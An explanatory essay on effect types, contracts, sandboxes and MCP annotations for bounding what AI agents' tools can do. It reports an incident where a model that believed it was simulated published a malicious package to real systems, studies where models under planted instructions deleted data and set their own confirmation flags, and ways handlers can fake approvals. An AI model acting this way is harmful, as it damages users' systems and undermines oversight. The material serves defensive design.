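Relying on a model to know which of its actions are simulated can be risky. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a prompt told Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model published a malicious Python package that ran on 15 real systems. It repeatedly said that its environment was simulated, but Anthropic concluded that its reasoning was biased towards that view despite considerable evidence against it.

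A contract in ETAS applies in the same way to real and simulated requests, however the model classifies them, but this depends on every action going through ETAS.

Handlers also make the summary less precise. If a program has the summary A and its handler's own code has the summary A_h, then the handled program has the summary

pref(A ∥ A_h*)

The symbol ∥ mixes two sequences in every possible way while keeping the order within each. The star covers the case where the handler runs many times, and `pref` adds every unfinished sequence because a handler may end the program early. A handler in ETAS can resume a program at most once per request, because A wouldn't cover the requests repeated in a second run.

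Consider the earlier handler `drafts`, which catches `send_mail` and writes a draft with `write_out`. Suppose a program calls `ask` and then `send_mail`, and the contract permits all three operations but requires `ask` before `write_out`. Where the developer puts the handler affects the result:

| `drafts` surrounds | Summary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| the whole program | pref((ask ; send_mail) ∥ write_out*) | left to a monitor |
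| only the email | ask ; pref(send_mail ∥ write_out*) | proved |

Both versions behave identically and obey the contract. But the mixing in the first summary allows `write_out` to come before `ask`, so the compiler can't use that summary to prove that the contract holds, even though that order can't actually happen.

### A request for approval is not an approval

The letter g in a summary means that the program asked. It doesn't record the answer, and several kinds of program can satisfy ApprovedApply without proper consent:

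- A program can ignore the answer. If `apply` wrote the patch whether or not `ok` was true, its summary would be g ; w, which passes.
- A handler can catch the approval request and always answer yes. The request still counts towards the contract, although no user ever sees it.
- A program can ask about one patch and apply another, because the summary lists operations without their arguments.
- A program can ask once and then write a hundred times, because P allows any number of writes after the first approval request.

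A developer can't fix the last problem by writing a stricter contract. The contract language can permit operations, forbid them and require one to come before another. If a contract accepts gw, it must also accept gww, since the same approval request comes before both writes. A regular expression such as (g ; (1 ⊔ w))* would allow at most one write per request, but the contract language can't express it.

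ETAS leaves consent to the host. Before each operation, the host calls `grant`, a function that receives the actual arguments and the record of the run so far. It can check that the path is permitted and that the user agreed to this particular patch. The host could therefore reject all four programs even if they compile, provided its developers wrote `grant` to catch these cases.

Contracts are more useful for enforcing a rule across function calls. Tan and colleagues cite a bug report about Goose, an open-source agent whose sub-agents bypassed the approval mode of the agent that started them. In ETAS, when a function with a contract calls another function, the caller's monitor stays active and also checks the called function's requests. A parent agent's contract therefore still applies to any sub-agent it calls in this way.

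### What the theorems guarantee

Tan and colleagues prove ordinary type safety and three results about effects, by induction on the steps of a run. Suppose a complete program has the judgement ∅ ⊢ e : τ ! ε ▷ A, where ∅ means that it uses no names from outside. Then for every finite run:

1. The program's requests form a sequence in A, or the beginning of one if the program hasn't finished. Every operation that the host carries out is in ε.
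2. The requests that pass the monitor always satisfy the contract. If the compiler has proved the contract, removing the monitor doesn't change any successful run.
3. Every handled request stays in the record, and a handler can't make the host act without the usual checks.

The theorems assume a finite, closed set of operations. The compiler needs such a set to build the automaton, which must have a transition for each operation, so the theorems don't cover a tool that appears during the run.

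They also assume complete mediation: the host controls every action, and its operations have no unreported effects. An agent with its own network connection could send mail without ETAS detecting any request.

Finally, the theorems about consent show only that the host consults `grant` before acting. They hold for any such function, including one that approves everything, so they don't guarantee that the answer from `grant` is sensible.

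### How well has ETAS been tested?

Tan and colleagues wrote Nomo, a 7,671-line coding agent, in ETAS and tested the part that decides whether to read a file or search the source. They replaced the model and the tools with handlers that returned scripted responses, then ran 10 scenarios. Four finished normally and six stopped where they should have. The handlers correctly handled all 19 requests (12 model calls, 5 file reads and 2 searches).

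With the handlers in place, the program needed only the console from the host, and no longer the file system or a model. Its request summary still listed all three kinds of handled operation. The compiler also rejected two faulty replacements for part of the agent, one with the wrong return type and one with an effect outside its declared limit.

None of the 19 requests was a write or an approval request, so the scenarios didn't test the approval rule. For that, there are six small programs:

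| Program | Compiler's decision |
|---|---|
| approval request, then write | accepted |
| the same program with a dry-run handler | accepted |
| write with no approval request | rejected |
| write, then approval request | rejected |
| handled write under a read-only contract | rejected |
| unhandled write with an empty effect row | rejected |

The compiler treated the handled write more strictly than the formal rules do. The rule for handlers always allows that the program may make no request, so under that rule a monitor would have to check this program. But the compiler detects that the program definitely requests a forbidden write.

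These tests show that the prototype does what its developers intended on small examples. They can't show how often the compiler would miss a violation or reject good code, because the same people designed the checks, wrote the programs and chose the faults. No live model took part, and nobody tried to attack the agent. The evidence about attacks is stronger for TACIT and ELBA, since both were tested against planted instructions on AgentDojo.

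Tan and colleagues tested the mathematics more thoroughly. They wrote a separate model in Python and compared it with a direct reading of the rules on 384 contracts. For each contract, they tried all 1,093 sequences of up to six requests drawn from three operations. All 419,712 comparisons agreed. This is much better evidence than six examples, although the test could have missed an error that appears only in longer sequences. The result supports the translation of contracts into automata, but not the Rust compiler that developers would use.

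In a further experiment, two agents revised their own prompts and processing code over five generations. Each revision could run only if it compiled under fixed limits on its effects and requests. The agent for financial questions improved from 69.9% to 78.9% accuracy on 256 questions, and the one for patent questions from 30% to 72% on 50. The agents could therefore improve within the limits, but the accuracy scores don't show whether the limits stopped any harmful changes.

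### An agent calculus without effects

*λ_A* (Liu, 2026) defines a small typed language that describes how an agent combines model calls, tools, loops and memory. Proofs checked in Coq show that well-typed agents don't fail in undefined ways and that loops with a step limit end, assuming that each model or tool call returns. But the types describe only values, not effects, so a model call and a tool that sends its input to a stranger can both have the type of a function from string to string.

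Liu leaves an effect system to future work and sketches a few rules for it. Running one agent after another would combine their effects in order, and a loop of n steps would repeat the step's effect n times. The sketch gives every tool the same effect, `io`, which, like `IO` in Haskell, would not distinguish one kind of action from another. A host could see that an agent called a model and then used a tool, but not whether the tool read the repository or sent an email.

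Many developers describe an agent in a configuration file, but 46% of the production configurations in Liu's survey relied on Python code for part of their meaning. A tool that looked for errors only in the configuration files was right about 54% of the time, compared with 96% to 100% when it also read the Python code. An effect checker for existing agents would probably need to read both.

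## What effect can be given to a tool that can do almost anything?

The repository assistant's shell has the effect "almost anything". To put that in a type, let ⊤ stand for the set of every effect:

```
shell : text → text ! ⊤
```

This label is sound, because no command has an effect outside ⊤, but it is useless for checking a footprint. Any program that calls the shell gets ⊤ from the application rule, and the union of ⊤ with another set is still ⊤. So a program that uses the shell to count the lines in a file gets the same label as one that uses it to erase the disk. The host rejects both unless the permitted footprint is also ⊤.

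A more useful label needs a real limit on what the tool can do. A programming language can impose one on tools written in it. For other tools, including the shell, the limit has to come from outside the program, usually from the operating system.

### Tools whose names don't fix their footprints

| Tool | What a sound label has to include |
|---|---|
| `shell` | everything that the user's account can do |
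| `write_file`, which takes any path | writing to every file that the account can change |
| `query`, which takes any database command | everything that the database login can do |
| a tool from a newly added local server | the same as the shell |
| a tool from a newly added remote server | sending it the arguments, and everything its credentials allow |

Examining a shell command before it runs doesn't usually reveal its footprint. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a checker on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. The checker caught 95.8% of the invalid commands, with a false-positive rate of 10.0%. But it checks only that the syntax is valid, that the program exists and that the program accepts the flags. `rm -r src` meets all three conditions, and it deletes the source code.

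For `write_file`, a more precise type could mention the argument:

```
write_file : (p : path, text) → nothing ! {write p}
```

If a program passes the literal path `"out/report.txt"`, the checker can compare it with the permitted footprint. If the program instead builds a path `p` from text it has just read, the checker can't determine which file `p` names and has to assume it could be any file.

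Database commands are harder still, because one string can read a table, change it or delete it. The checker would need to analyze the database's language as well as the program's.

Tan and colleagues assume a closed set of operations, which excludes any server the user adds during a run. However, a host that checks each program when the model submits it can add the new server's tools to Γ before checking the next program. The host then needs a label for each tool, and it can't rely on the server's own declaration unless someone has verified it.

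A local server normally runs with the user's permissions, so without further limits its label is ⊤. A remote server can't open the user's files by itself, so its label is narrower. But if the user has given it an access token for a calendar, the label has to include every change the token permits.

### One file or every file

Even an accurate label for a small region can hide a large difference. Suppose the host offers two more tools:

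```
list_repo   : nothing → list text ! {read repo}
delete_repo : text → nothing ! {write repo}
```

Here are two programs that use them, where `head` returns the first item in a list:

```
delete_repo (head (list_repo ()))

map (delete_repo, list_repo ())
```

An action that deletes a single file and one that deletes every file in the repository both have the effects {read repo, write repo}, because a set doesn't count how often an effect happens. The same problem occurs in a database, where leaving the condition off a delete command can empty a whole table.

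The host could give each file its own region, but only if the files are known in advance and the checker can determine which one the program will delete. Otherwise the files have to share a region, as the cells of the matrix do in FX-87.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* sorts tools into four classes: pure, read, write and destructive. A destructive tool makes an irreversible change. This distinction lets a verifier treat a deletion differently from an edit. On one set of test tasks, the verifier counted 94 cases in which the base model deleted or sent something without confirmation. But deleting one file and deleting a thousand are both in the destructive class, so a user who has to confirm the action needs to see the arguments as well as the class.

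### Why an effect variable doesn't help

Effect polymorphism might seem to offer a way out:

```
shell : ∀ε. text → text ! ε
```

This type is false because it allows ε to be any set of effects. A programmer could set ε = ∅, and the checker would then treat the shell as pure. The type of `retry` is different because ε also appears in the type of the tool that the caller passes in. A shell command is only text, so its type contains no effects for ε to match.

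A developer can use a variable for a tool that someone will choose later:

```
review : ∀ε. (text → text ! ε) → nothing ! {read repo, write out} ∪ ε
```

The developer can now write and check `review` without knowing which tool it will be given. But before the host runs a program that calls `review`, it must identify the tool the program passes in and replace ε with that tool's effects. If the tool is the shell, ε becomes ⊤ and the program still fails the check.

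A host could use an absolute modality, as in Tang and Lindley's system, to require callers to pass in a tool that only reads the repository. The checker would then reject the shell at the point where the program passes it in. This would give a clearer error message, but the agent would still have no shell.

### Bounding code by the capabilities it receives

Many open-ended tools are pieces of code, such as plugins or downloaded libraries. *Capabilities: Effects for Free* (Craig, Potanin and colleagues, 2018) shows how to bound the effects of such code without annotating it or analysing what it does.

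Their method needs a language without ambient authority, which is the ability to use a resource just by naming it. In Java, a logging library can import the file functions and open any file the process can reach. In a capability-safe language, the library can use a file only if some other code passes it a capability for that file. The same group's *Capabilities and Effects* (2017) gives an example that looks like this in the notation used here:

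```
import log : text → nothing ! {write file} in e
```

The code `e` could be an entire program from a source that the user trusts only to write to a log. Its only way to affect anything is to call `log`, so its effects are at most {write file}.

The 2018 typing rule is:

```
Import         given     Γ ⊢ c : σ ! ε₁
                         x : erase(σ) ⊢ e : τ
                         effects(σ) ⊆ ε
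                         ho-effects(annot(τ, ∅)) ⊆ ε
                         ho-safe(σ, ε)
               conclude  Γ ⊢ import(ε) x = c in e : annot(τ, ε) ! ε ∪ ε₁
```

Here `c` is the capability that the unannotated code `e` receives under the name `x`, and ε is the set of effects that the developer allows. The function `erase` removes the effects from a type, while `annot(τ, ε)` writes ε on the arrows in τ. The other conditions work as follows:

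- The code `e` has to pass an ordinary type check with only `x` in scope. It therefore can't use any other capability.
- Every effect that `e` could cause by using `x` has to be in ε. This is the set effects(σ).
- The result of `e` may be a function that takes a capability as an argument. If it returns a function that writes to whatever file it receives, ε has to include writing to files. Otherwise, the type would describe that function as pure.
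- Any function passed to `e` has to accept arguments with all the effects in ε. Suppose `e` receives a file and a function `go` that accepts only pure functions. Since `erase` has removed the effects from the type of `go`, `e` could wrap a write to the file in a function and pass it to `go`. The condition ho-safe(σ, ε) prevents this.

For the repository assistant, `e` might be a third-party formatter, and the host could pass it this function:

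```
save = λt. write_out ("report.txt", t)
```

The type of `save` is `text → nothing ! {write out}`. If the formatter returns nothing and passes the ordinary type check, the rule gives it the effects `{write out}`, however long its code is. It could still write nonsense to the report, but it couldn't send mail.

The bound depends on everything the code could do with a capability, even operations it never performs. Craig and colleagues describe a logger that holds a capability for a file but only appends to it. The capability permits every operation on the file, so the rule rejects the logger if the developer allows only appending. For the rule to accept the logger, the developer would have to pass it a narrower function, as with `save`.

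A function with an effect variable can have a needlessly large bound too. In another of the group's examples, a function accepts writers for files or for network sockets. If the code that receives this function has only a file writer, that code can never write to a socket, so {write file} is a safe bound. Craig and colleagues had not finished the rules for this case in 2017.

The method works for a formatter because the host can load it into a capability-safe language. It doesn't work for the shell, which starts a separate process outside the language. That process has ambient authority, since it can open any file the user's account can. If a program receives the shell as a capability, effects(σ) is ⊤, and by the rule the program can do anything, which is correct.

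### Stoic functions

Liu, Stucki and colleagues, in *Stoic*, use capabilities in a similar way but don't write sets of effects in types. A stoic function, A → B, may use only the capabilities in its arguments. A free function, A ⇒ B, may also use capabilities from the surrounding code. The rule for stoic functions is:

```
Stoic          given     pure(Γ) ⊢ v : τ₁ ⇒ τ₂
                         v is a value
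               conclude  Γ ⊢ v : τ₁ → τ₂
```

The operation `pure` removes every capability and every free function from Γ. If the function still passes the type check, it can't have captured any of them.

A helper of type (text ⇒ text) → text can therefore have no external effects beyond those of the function it receives. This is close to the guarantee that ∀ε gives, but it doesn't require an effect variable. Haskell's type (text → IO text) → IO text doesn't guarantee this, because the helper could also perform its own input and output.

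The function has to be a value already, because code that computes a function can create something for that function to capture:

```
let m = new r 0 in
λx. set (m, x)
```

This code uses no outside capabilities, but it returns a function that shares the location `m` between calls. If the checker treated the result as stoic, two calls that appear independent could interfere with each other or communicate secretly through `m`.

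The import rule gives the host a set to compare with the permitted footprint. A stoic type only relates a function's effects to its arguments, so the host still has to know the effects of what it passes in. For example, if a program passes the shell to a stoic helper, the helper can run any command. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their types can be less precise than effect sets, since a free function's effects are unknown.

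Programmers can mix the two kinds of function, for instance by starting with free functions and making some of them stoic later.

### Unknown effects with checks at run time

*A Theory of Gradual Effect Systems* (Bañados Schwerter, Garcia and Tanter, 2014) gives another way to mix checked and unchecked code. It adds an unknown effect, written ¿. The set `{read repo, ¿}` stands for any set that contains `read repo`, with or without other effects.

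This is different from ⊤. A tool labelled ⊤ may do everything, so the checker rejects it. For a tool labelled ¿, the checker assumes that the effects might fit the permitted footprint and leaves the decision to run time. More precisely, it accepts a set if at least one of its possible meanings fits. With the permitted footprint {read repo, write out}, the results are:

| Tool's label | Checker's decision |
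|---|---|
| {read repo} | accept |
| {read repo, ¿} | accept, with checks at run time for the unknown effects |
| {send mail, ¿} | reject |
| ⊤ | reject |

A programmer can also hide an expression's effects by adding `:: ¿` to it. Here is the earlier program with a branch that never runs:

```
let debug = false in
let done = write_out ("report.txt", "finished") in
if debug then (send_mail ("dev@example.com", "finished") :: ¿) else ()
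```

The checker now accepts the program and inserts a test, `has {send mail}`, around the email. Because `debug` is false, the program finishes without reaching the test. If `debug` were true, the test would fail and stop the program after it had written the report but before it sent the email.

A second construct, `restrict`, limits the permissions available to part of a program. If its set contains ¿, however, it doesn't remove any permissions.

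Bañados Schwerter and colleagues prove that a program never performs an effect without permission. Either the checker establishes the permission in advance, or a `has` test checks for it at run time before the effect. They contrast this with Scala's older effect plugin, which let programmers switch off checking with an annotation but added no run-time tests.

The drawback is that some violations appear only after a program has started. If every operation has a `:: ¿` around it, all the checking happens at run time. The more effects a programmer declares, the more problems the checker can find before the program runs.

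Gradual effects suit a plugin whose developer hasn't declared its effects, provided that all its operations go through the language. They don't suit the shell, because the language can run a test before starting a command but can't control what the command does next. To be safe, the test would have to require permission for everything.

¿ ranges over a finite set of known effects, so the host has to add a new server's effects to that set before ¿ can include them. Some servers also don't declare their result types. *Gradual type-and-effect systems*, a later version of the work, combines unknown effects with unknown types.

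### Splitting a tool into narrower ones

The host can avoid the shell by providing separate tools for the jobs that the agent needs to do:

```
count_todos : nothing → number ! {read repo}
find_report : number → text ! {read reports}
to_out      : text → OutPath
write_at    : (OutPath, text) → nothing ! {write out}
```

`find_report` runs a fixed database query with one blank that accepts only a number. `to_out` checks at run time that a string names a file in the output folder. If it does, `to_out` returns a value of type `OutPath`; otherwise, it stops the program. The checker can then verify that `write_at` affects only `out`, even if the program computed the path.

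(An `OutPath` should hold an open file instead of the checked text. Otherwise, another process could replace the file with a link to somewhere else between the check and the write.)

Someone has to write each of these tools, and the agent can do only what the developers anticipated.

A narrow type also doesn't make an external program safer. Odersky and colleagues give `sbt`, a Scala build tool, as one example for TACIT's list of permitted commands, and they recommend adding a sandbox where security is critical.

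### Running a build in a sandbox

Suppose the repository assistant is allowed to build the project so that it can include compiler warnings in its report. The host gives it a tool called `build`, which takes no arguments and always runs `make`. This tool looks much narrower than a shell.

`make` follows instructions in a file in the repository, and those instructions often run the project's own scripts and tests. If a contributor adds a line that uploads the user's private keys, the same command will have a new effect the next time it runs. Because the command's name determines only which program starts, its label has to be ⊤ (any effect) unless something else limits what the program can do.

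A sandbox can provide the limits. The host asks the operating system to run the build with access to just two folders: it can read `repo`, and it can read and write `out`. It has no network access and can't contact other programs. Every process that the build starts is under the same limits. (The compiler and its libraries have to be available too, but the host can treat them as part of the tool, like the code of `read_repo`.)

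The type can now state the sandbox's limits:

```
build : nothing → text ! {read repo, read out, write out}
```

Here is a program that uses it:

```
let log = build () in                   {read repo, read out, write out}
write_out ("report.txt", log)           {write out}
```

The checker still rejects this program because the assistant's permitted footprint doesn't include `read out`. The host can't leave that effect out of the label, since an old file in `out` could change what the build does. The host can either add `read out` to the permitted footprint or give the build an empty private folder instead of `out`. The checker can mask the effects on a private folder under the same conditions as for the earlier scratch folder.

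| How the build runs | Label | Fits {read repo, write out}? |
|---|---|---|
| with the user's permissions | ⊤ | no |
| with `repo` read-only and `out` writable | {read repo, read out, write out} | only if the host adds `read out` |
| with `repo` read-only and a private folder | {read repo} | yes |

The type lets the checker account for tools that the sandbox doesn't control. Suppose a program builds the project and then mails the log to someone. The sandbox controls the build, but `send_mail` runs outside it. The checker can combine the effects of both tools and reject the program before the build starts.

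The same approach works for the shell. If every command runs in the two-folder sandbox, the shell's label is {read repo, read out, write out}, even though the model can write any command. For a database, the host can use a login that can read only one table. The host can run a local server in a sandbox, but for a remote server it can only limit the credentials and data that the program sends.

Some builds will fail under these limits. Many save files next to the source code, which is impossible if `repo` is read-only. Others download libraries, which the host would have to fetch beforehand with a separate tool. A build that does run can still delete every report in `out`. Its log could also contain instructions aimed at the model, although any program the model then writes has to pass the same check.

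The label also depends on the sandbox's settings, which the type checker doesn't inspect. If an administrator makes `repo` writable and forgets to update the type, the checker will accept programs that can change the source code. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a static analysis by Adam and colleagues that summarizes tools' effects and checks how agents use sandboxes. Such an analysis might catch some of these mismatches.

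## Who checks that a tool does only what its declared effects say?

An effect checker assumes that each tool's signature is accurate. When the host runs a tool in a sandbox, the host sets the limits stated in the signature. For most other tools, the signature depends on the developer's description, which nobody routinely checks against the code.

### What one false signature does

Suppose the repository assistant's host adds a word counter from a stranger's server:

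```
count_words : text → number ! ∅
```

The tool does count words, but it also uploads the text to a statistics service. Here is a program that uses it, with the effects that the checker assigns to each line:

```
let t = read_repo "README.md" in           {read repo}
let n = count_words t in                   ∅
write_out ("report.txt", to_text n)        {write out}
```

The total fits the permitted footprint, so the host runs the program and the README leaves the machine.

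The soundness theorem is still true, but it assumes that every name in scope has the type that Γ gives it, and `count_words` doesn't. The proof fails at the call because nobody checked the tool's body against the empty effect set on its arrow. The call's trace could contain anything, so the whole program's trace could too.

The theorem now guarantees nothing about this program's effects. It doesn't even rule out a change to the repository, although the other two tools have accurate signatures. The same goes for every program that uses `count_words`. A program that never mentions the tool keeps its guarantee, since it would also pass the check with `count_words` removed from Γ. (If the server runs locally, though, it could read the user's files between calls, and no program's effect set covers that.)

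A tool wrongly declared to have no effects can do particular harm. TACIT lets pure functions work on secret data, so a tool that the checker wrongly treats as pure could receive a secret and upload it.

Haskell's `unsafePerformIO` and Scala's `@assumeSafe` also let code bypass the compiler's checks, but a reviewer can usually read that code. An MCP tool may run on a stranger's computer, where the reviewer can't inspect it.

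### MCP's four hints

MCP lets a developer attach annotations to a tool, and four of them describe its behaviour. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists them with their defaults in a post from March:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool doesn't modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy something instead of only adding | true |
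| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool deals with outside entities, such as websites | true |

The protocol has since been updated, but Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no change to these hints. By default, a tool without annotations is treated as one that modifies things, may destroy them, isn't safe to repeat and reaches the outside world. This is close to giving it the effect ⊤, so a host that follows the defaults is safe when a developer leaves the hints out.

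A developer can also set the hints wrongly. Nothing in the protocol prevents a tool with `readOnlyHint: true` from deleting files, so the specification says clients may trust hints only from trusted servers. Each client decides which servers those are. According to the March post, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

When MCP's developers first discussed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it can't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. The compromise was to call all annotations hints.

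### Hints and effect rows

| | MCP hints | Effect row |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | four yes-or-no flags | any operations the host defines |
| Granularity | one answer for the whole tool | each operation separately |
| Several calls together | no rule | union of the rows |
| Checking | none | the compiler checks code against its row, but takes tools' rows on trust |

The hints are too coarse to state the assistant's permitted footprint. A tool that overwrites files in `repo` and one that overwrites files in `out` would have the same four values. `read_repo` would also have the same values as a tool that reads the user's private keys.

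Unlike rows, the hints include `idempotentHint`, which would tell the developer of `retry` which tools are safe to repeat. But a program may not be safe to repeat even if each of its calls is. Copying `a.txt` to `b.txt` is safe to repeat, and so is overwriting `a.txt` with "done". A program that makes the copy and then overwrites `a.txt` is not, because running it again replaces the saved copy in `b.txt` with "done".

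In March, developers had five open proposals for new annotations or related features, including labels for secrets and unsafe output. More annotations would make hints more useful without ensuring that they are true. In its post, Model Context Protocol suggests asking whether each proposal is a hint or a contract. It says an annotation that is useful only when true belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it, such as the authorization layer or the runtime. By that standard, a signature in Γ is a contract, so a host shouldn't fill Γ from hints alone.

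### How often descriptions leave effects out

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, compared what tools do with what their descriptions say. They write Ψ_claim for the effects that a description discloses and Ψ_act for the effects that the code has. A tool has undeclared side effects when

```
Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim
```

A tool violates its description if it has an effect that the description doesn't list, and the same condition makes a function's signature false. Listing extra effects isn't a violation, just as sub-effecting allows a signature to list effects the function doesn't have.

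The study started with 19,200 tools from 2,214 MCP servers written in Python. Of these, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 to check. For each one, a program collected the tool's main function, the helper functions it calls (up to three levels deep) and any sensitive operations, such as network requests. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compared the code with the description. One prompt asked whether the two were consistent, and another asked whether they were inconsistent. If the model's answers contradicted each other, a third prompt was used to decide.

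The checker found 1,907 inconsistent tools, on 775 of the servers. In about three-quarters of these, the main problem was that the tool's function didn't match its description, most often because the description promised too much. In the other 24.8%, or about 470 tools, the main problem was an undeclared side effect. That is just under 3% of the tools with descriptions. Some examples:

- A tool described as saving generated code to a file also makes the file executable.
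- A tool described as converting a local PDF uploads the PDF to an outside service.
- A tool described as echoing a message adds a secret key from the server's settings to its reply.

To test the checker, two of the researchers examined 200 tools it had called inconsistent and 200 it had called consistent. It was wrong about 8 of the first group and 5 of the second. Shi and colleagues therefore report that it catches 97% of inconsistent tools, but that figure depends on sampling the two groups equally, and the checker called far more tools consistent than inconsistent. If the same error rates hold for all 17,030 tools, it caught only about 83% of the inconsistent ones and missed nearly 400. This estimate is rough because it relies on five mistakes, but it suggests that the published count of inconsistent tools is too low.

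The 3% figure is not an estimate of how many effect signatures would be false, because the study examined prose. An effect set claims that the tool has no other effects, but a developer who writes "converts a PDF" hasn't claimed that. Developers who had to list every effect might think of the upload, or they might copy a list from another tool, as some Java programmers do with `throws` clauses.

About 8% of the servers accounted for 60% of the inconsistent tools, so a host could avoid many of these tools by vetting servers before adding them.

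### Who asks before a destructive call?

A host that doesn't trust a tool's label can still ask the user before each call. The server can also ask, through elicitation, in which the host passes the server's question on to the user. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how often servers or hosts ask.

For the server side, they sampled 1,000 code repositories from MCP's official registry, taking the 200 with the most stars and 800 at random. They counted a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. A program flagged 1,995 tools as possibly destructive. Two language models then read the code of a sample of 366 and classified each tool, with a third model settling disagreements. The models judged 269 to be destructive. Two people later checked 60 of the tools and agreed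 with the models about the kind of confirmation in 58.

After correcting for the sampling and for tools that the program had missed, Yao and colleagues estimate:

| What the server does about a destructive tool | Share |
|---|---|
| neither marks it as destructive nor asks | 70% |
| marks it as destructive but doesn't ask | 20% |
| requires a confirmation that the model can supply itself | 8.9% |
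| asks the user | 0.7% |

The first two figures are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 43–88% and 6–44%. Their total of 90% is firmer, with an interval of 82–95%.

Of 168 tools that request user input through elicitation by default, 130 still run if the host can't pass on the request. Some developers rely on the host instead. According to its instructions, one mapping server skips its own confirmation because MCP clients already control destructive calls.

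Most hosts don't check this. Yao and colleagues had AI agents trace the default behaviour of 41 popular open-source hosts, made up of 25 applications and 16 toolkits for building agents. Thirty-two had no approval step for an ordinary MCP call. Seven asked for approval before such a call, one left the decision to a language model, and one, Codex CLI, decided from the tool's annotations. Marking a tool as destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41.

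The study paired the 269 destructive tools with the 25 applications, and in 60.7% of pairs nobody had to approve the call. In its tests with planted instructions, several inexpensive models deleted something the user hadn't asked them to delete. Where the server required a confirmation flag, the models usually set it themselves.

If every host followed MCP's defaults and asked for approval unless a tool was marked read-only or non-destructive, the unapproved share would fall to 5.4%. But users would also have to approve many more harmless calls. For flagged tools that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the application asks would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

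The remaining 5.4% is the closest either study comes to a count of false hints. In these pairs, a tool that the study classed as destructive is annotated as safe. Including the tools the program missed raises the figure to at least 10.6%. Some of these hints may not be false, though. MCP contrasts destructive changes with additive ones, so a developer could reasonably mark a tool that sends messages as non-destructive. The models also classed a few reversible actions as destructive.

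These shares count pairs of tools and hosts. They don't measure how often users encounter an unapproved call, since some pairs are much more common than others and users can change the defaults.

### Haven

Haven, a system from Brown University, works out a tool's effects from its code. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a `write_file` tool that also reports the length of each file to a metrics service. Its description mentions only the writing. Haven's analysis produces a summary called a synopsis, which in simplified form is:

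```
path      →  writes to files
content   →  writes to files, writes to the network
```

A synopsis records which inputs can influence which effects, whereas an effect row does not. A host could use the synopsis to give `write_file` the effects {write file, send web} without relying on the description.

Like a type checker, the analysis has to allow for `path` being any file. To narrow this, Haven adds small sandboxes inside the tool:

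1. The tool's developer wraps each operation on files or the network in a sandbox. The sandbox takes its settings from an extra argument to the tool.
2. The analysis produces the synopsis. It also verifies that every such operation goes through a sandbox and that the tool's code can't change the settings.
3. The server sends the synopsis to the host when it connects.
4. Before each call, a policy engine on the host compares the synopsis with the user's policy. It either refuses the call or allows it and sends the sandbox settings for that call.

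For example, the policy might allow writes only in the user's workspace and forbid network access while the agent works on private code. The engine can rule out network access before the call, and the sandbox checks the path when the tool tries to write.

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype on an existing MCP server written in Rust. They used three scenarios, each with a harmless version and a harmful one:

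- An agent saves a key to a settings file, but in the harmful version it guesses the wrong folder.
- An agent edits private code, but in the harmful version the server secretly collects metrics.
- An agent publishes a project online, but in the harmful version the project contains a secret key.

They recorded sessions with two of Anthropic's small models and replayed them under four kinds of protection:

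| Protection | Harmless versions allowed | Harmful versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| one fixed sandbox around the server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| code analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| analysis with small sandboxes | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

These six cases show that the parts can work together, but not how often Haven would make mistakes on ordinary servers. The researchers designed the scenarios, added the secret metrics themselves and assumed that a correct policy was available for every call. In the third scenario, that policy already reflected whether the project contained a key.

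Remote tools are harder to check. The developer runs the analysis, so the host needs proof that the server is running the code the developer analysed. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware certifies which program a machine is running. They say a full system needs this, but their prototype doesn't include it. If a company keeps its code private, the host can't analyse the tool itself and depends on the company for both the synopsis and the proof.

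The prototype also handles only Rust. Adam and colleagues expect a sound analysis of Python or JavaScript to be much harder and to reject more harmless calls. All 2,214 servers in Shi and colleagues' study were in Python, so the prototype couldn't have analysed any of them. The analysis also can't follow what happens inside a shell command, database query or web service that a tool uses.

### Two names for one resource

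Even if every tool has an accurate signature, the host can still draw a false conclusion when two region names cover the same resource, such as when `out` is a folder inside the repository.

Say that `out` is a folder on a shared company drive, and the user adds a server for that drive with this tool:

```
read_drive : text → text ! {read drive}
```

Both `write_out` and `read_drive` have accurate labels, but a program with the effects {write out} can change a file that `read_drive` returns. If the host's rules forbid changes to `drive`, the program still passes the check and changes `drive`. The rule for reordering also fails. Writing a file to `out` and reading it from `drive` appear not to interfere, but if a compiler swapped them, the program would read the old version.

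To state the missing condition, let ρ(r) be the set of real resources that the name r covers. The absence of `write s` from a program's effects shows that s is unchanged only if ρ(s) shares nothing with ρ(r) for any region r that the program may write. Regions of memory never overlap, but for tools from different servers, someone has to find the overlaps. The host can then enlarge each effect set before comparing it with the permitted footprint:

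```
enlarge(ε)  =  ε  ∪  {write s : ε contains write r, and ρ(r) overlaps ρ(s)}
```

It would treat reads the same way. Here {write out} becomes {write out, write drive}, and the host can see the conflict.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no shared naming scheme that a host could use to find such overlaps. When a server keeps something between calls, such as a shopping basket, MCP's guidance advises it to return a handle like `bsk_a1b2c3`. The handle is an ordinary string, which the guidance describes as "a name, not a capability". If two handles referred to the same basket, a host couldn't tell from the strings.

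### After the request arrives

Suppose the assistant gets a tool that pushes code to a shared repository and is honestly labeled {write shared_repo}. Many teams set up their repositories so that a push to a certain branch also updates the live website. A program that uses the tool can therefore change the website, even though its effect type doesn't include that.

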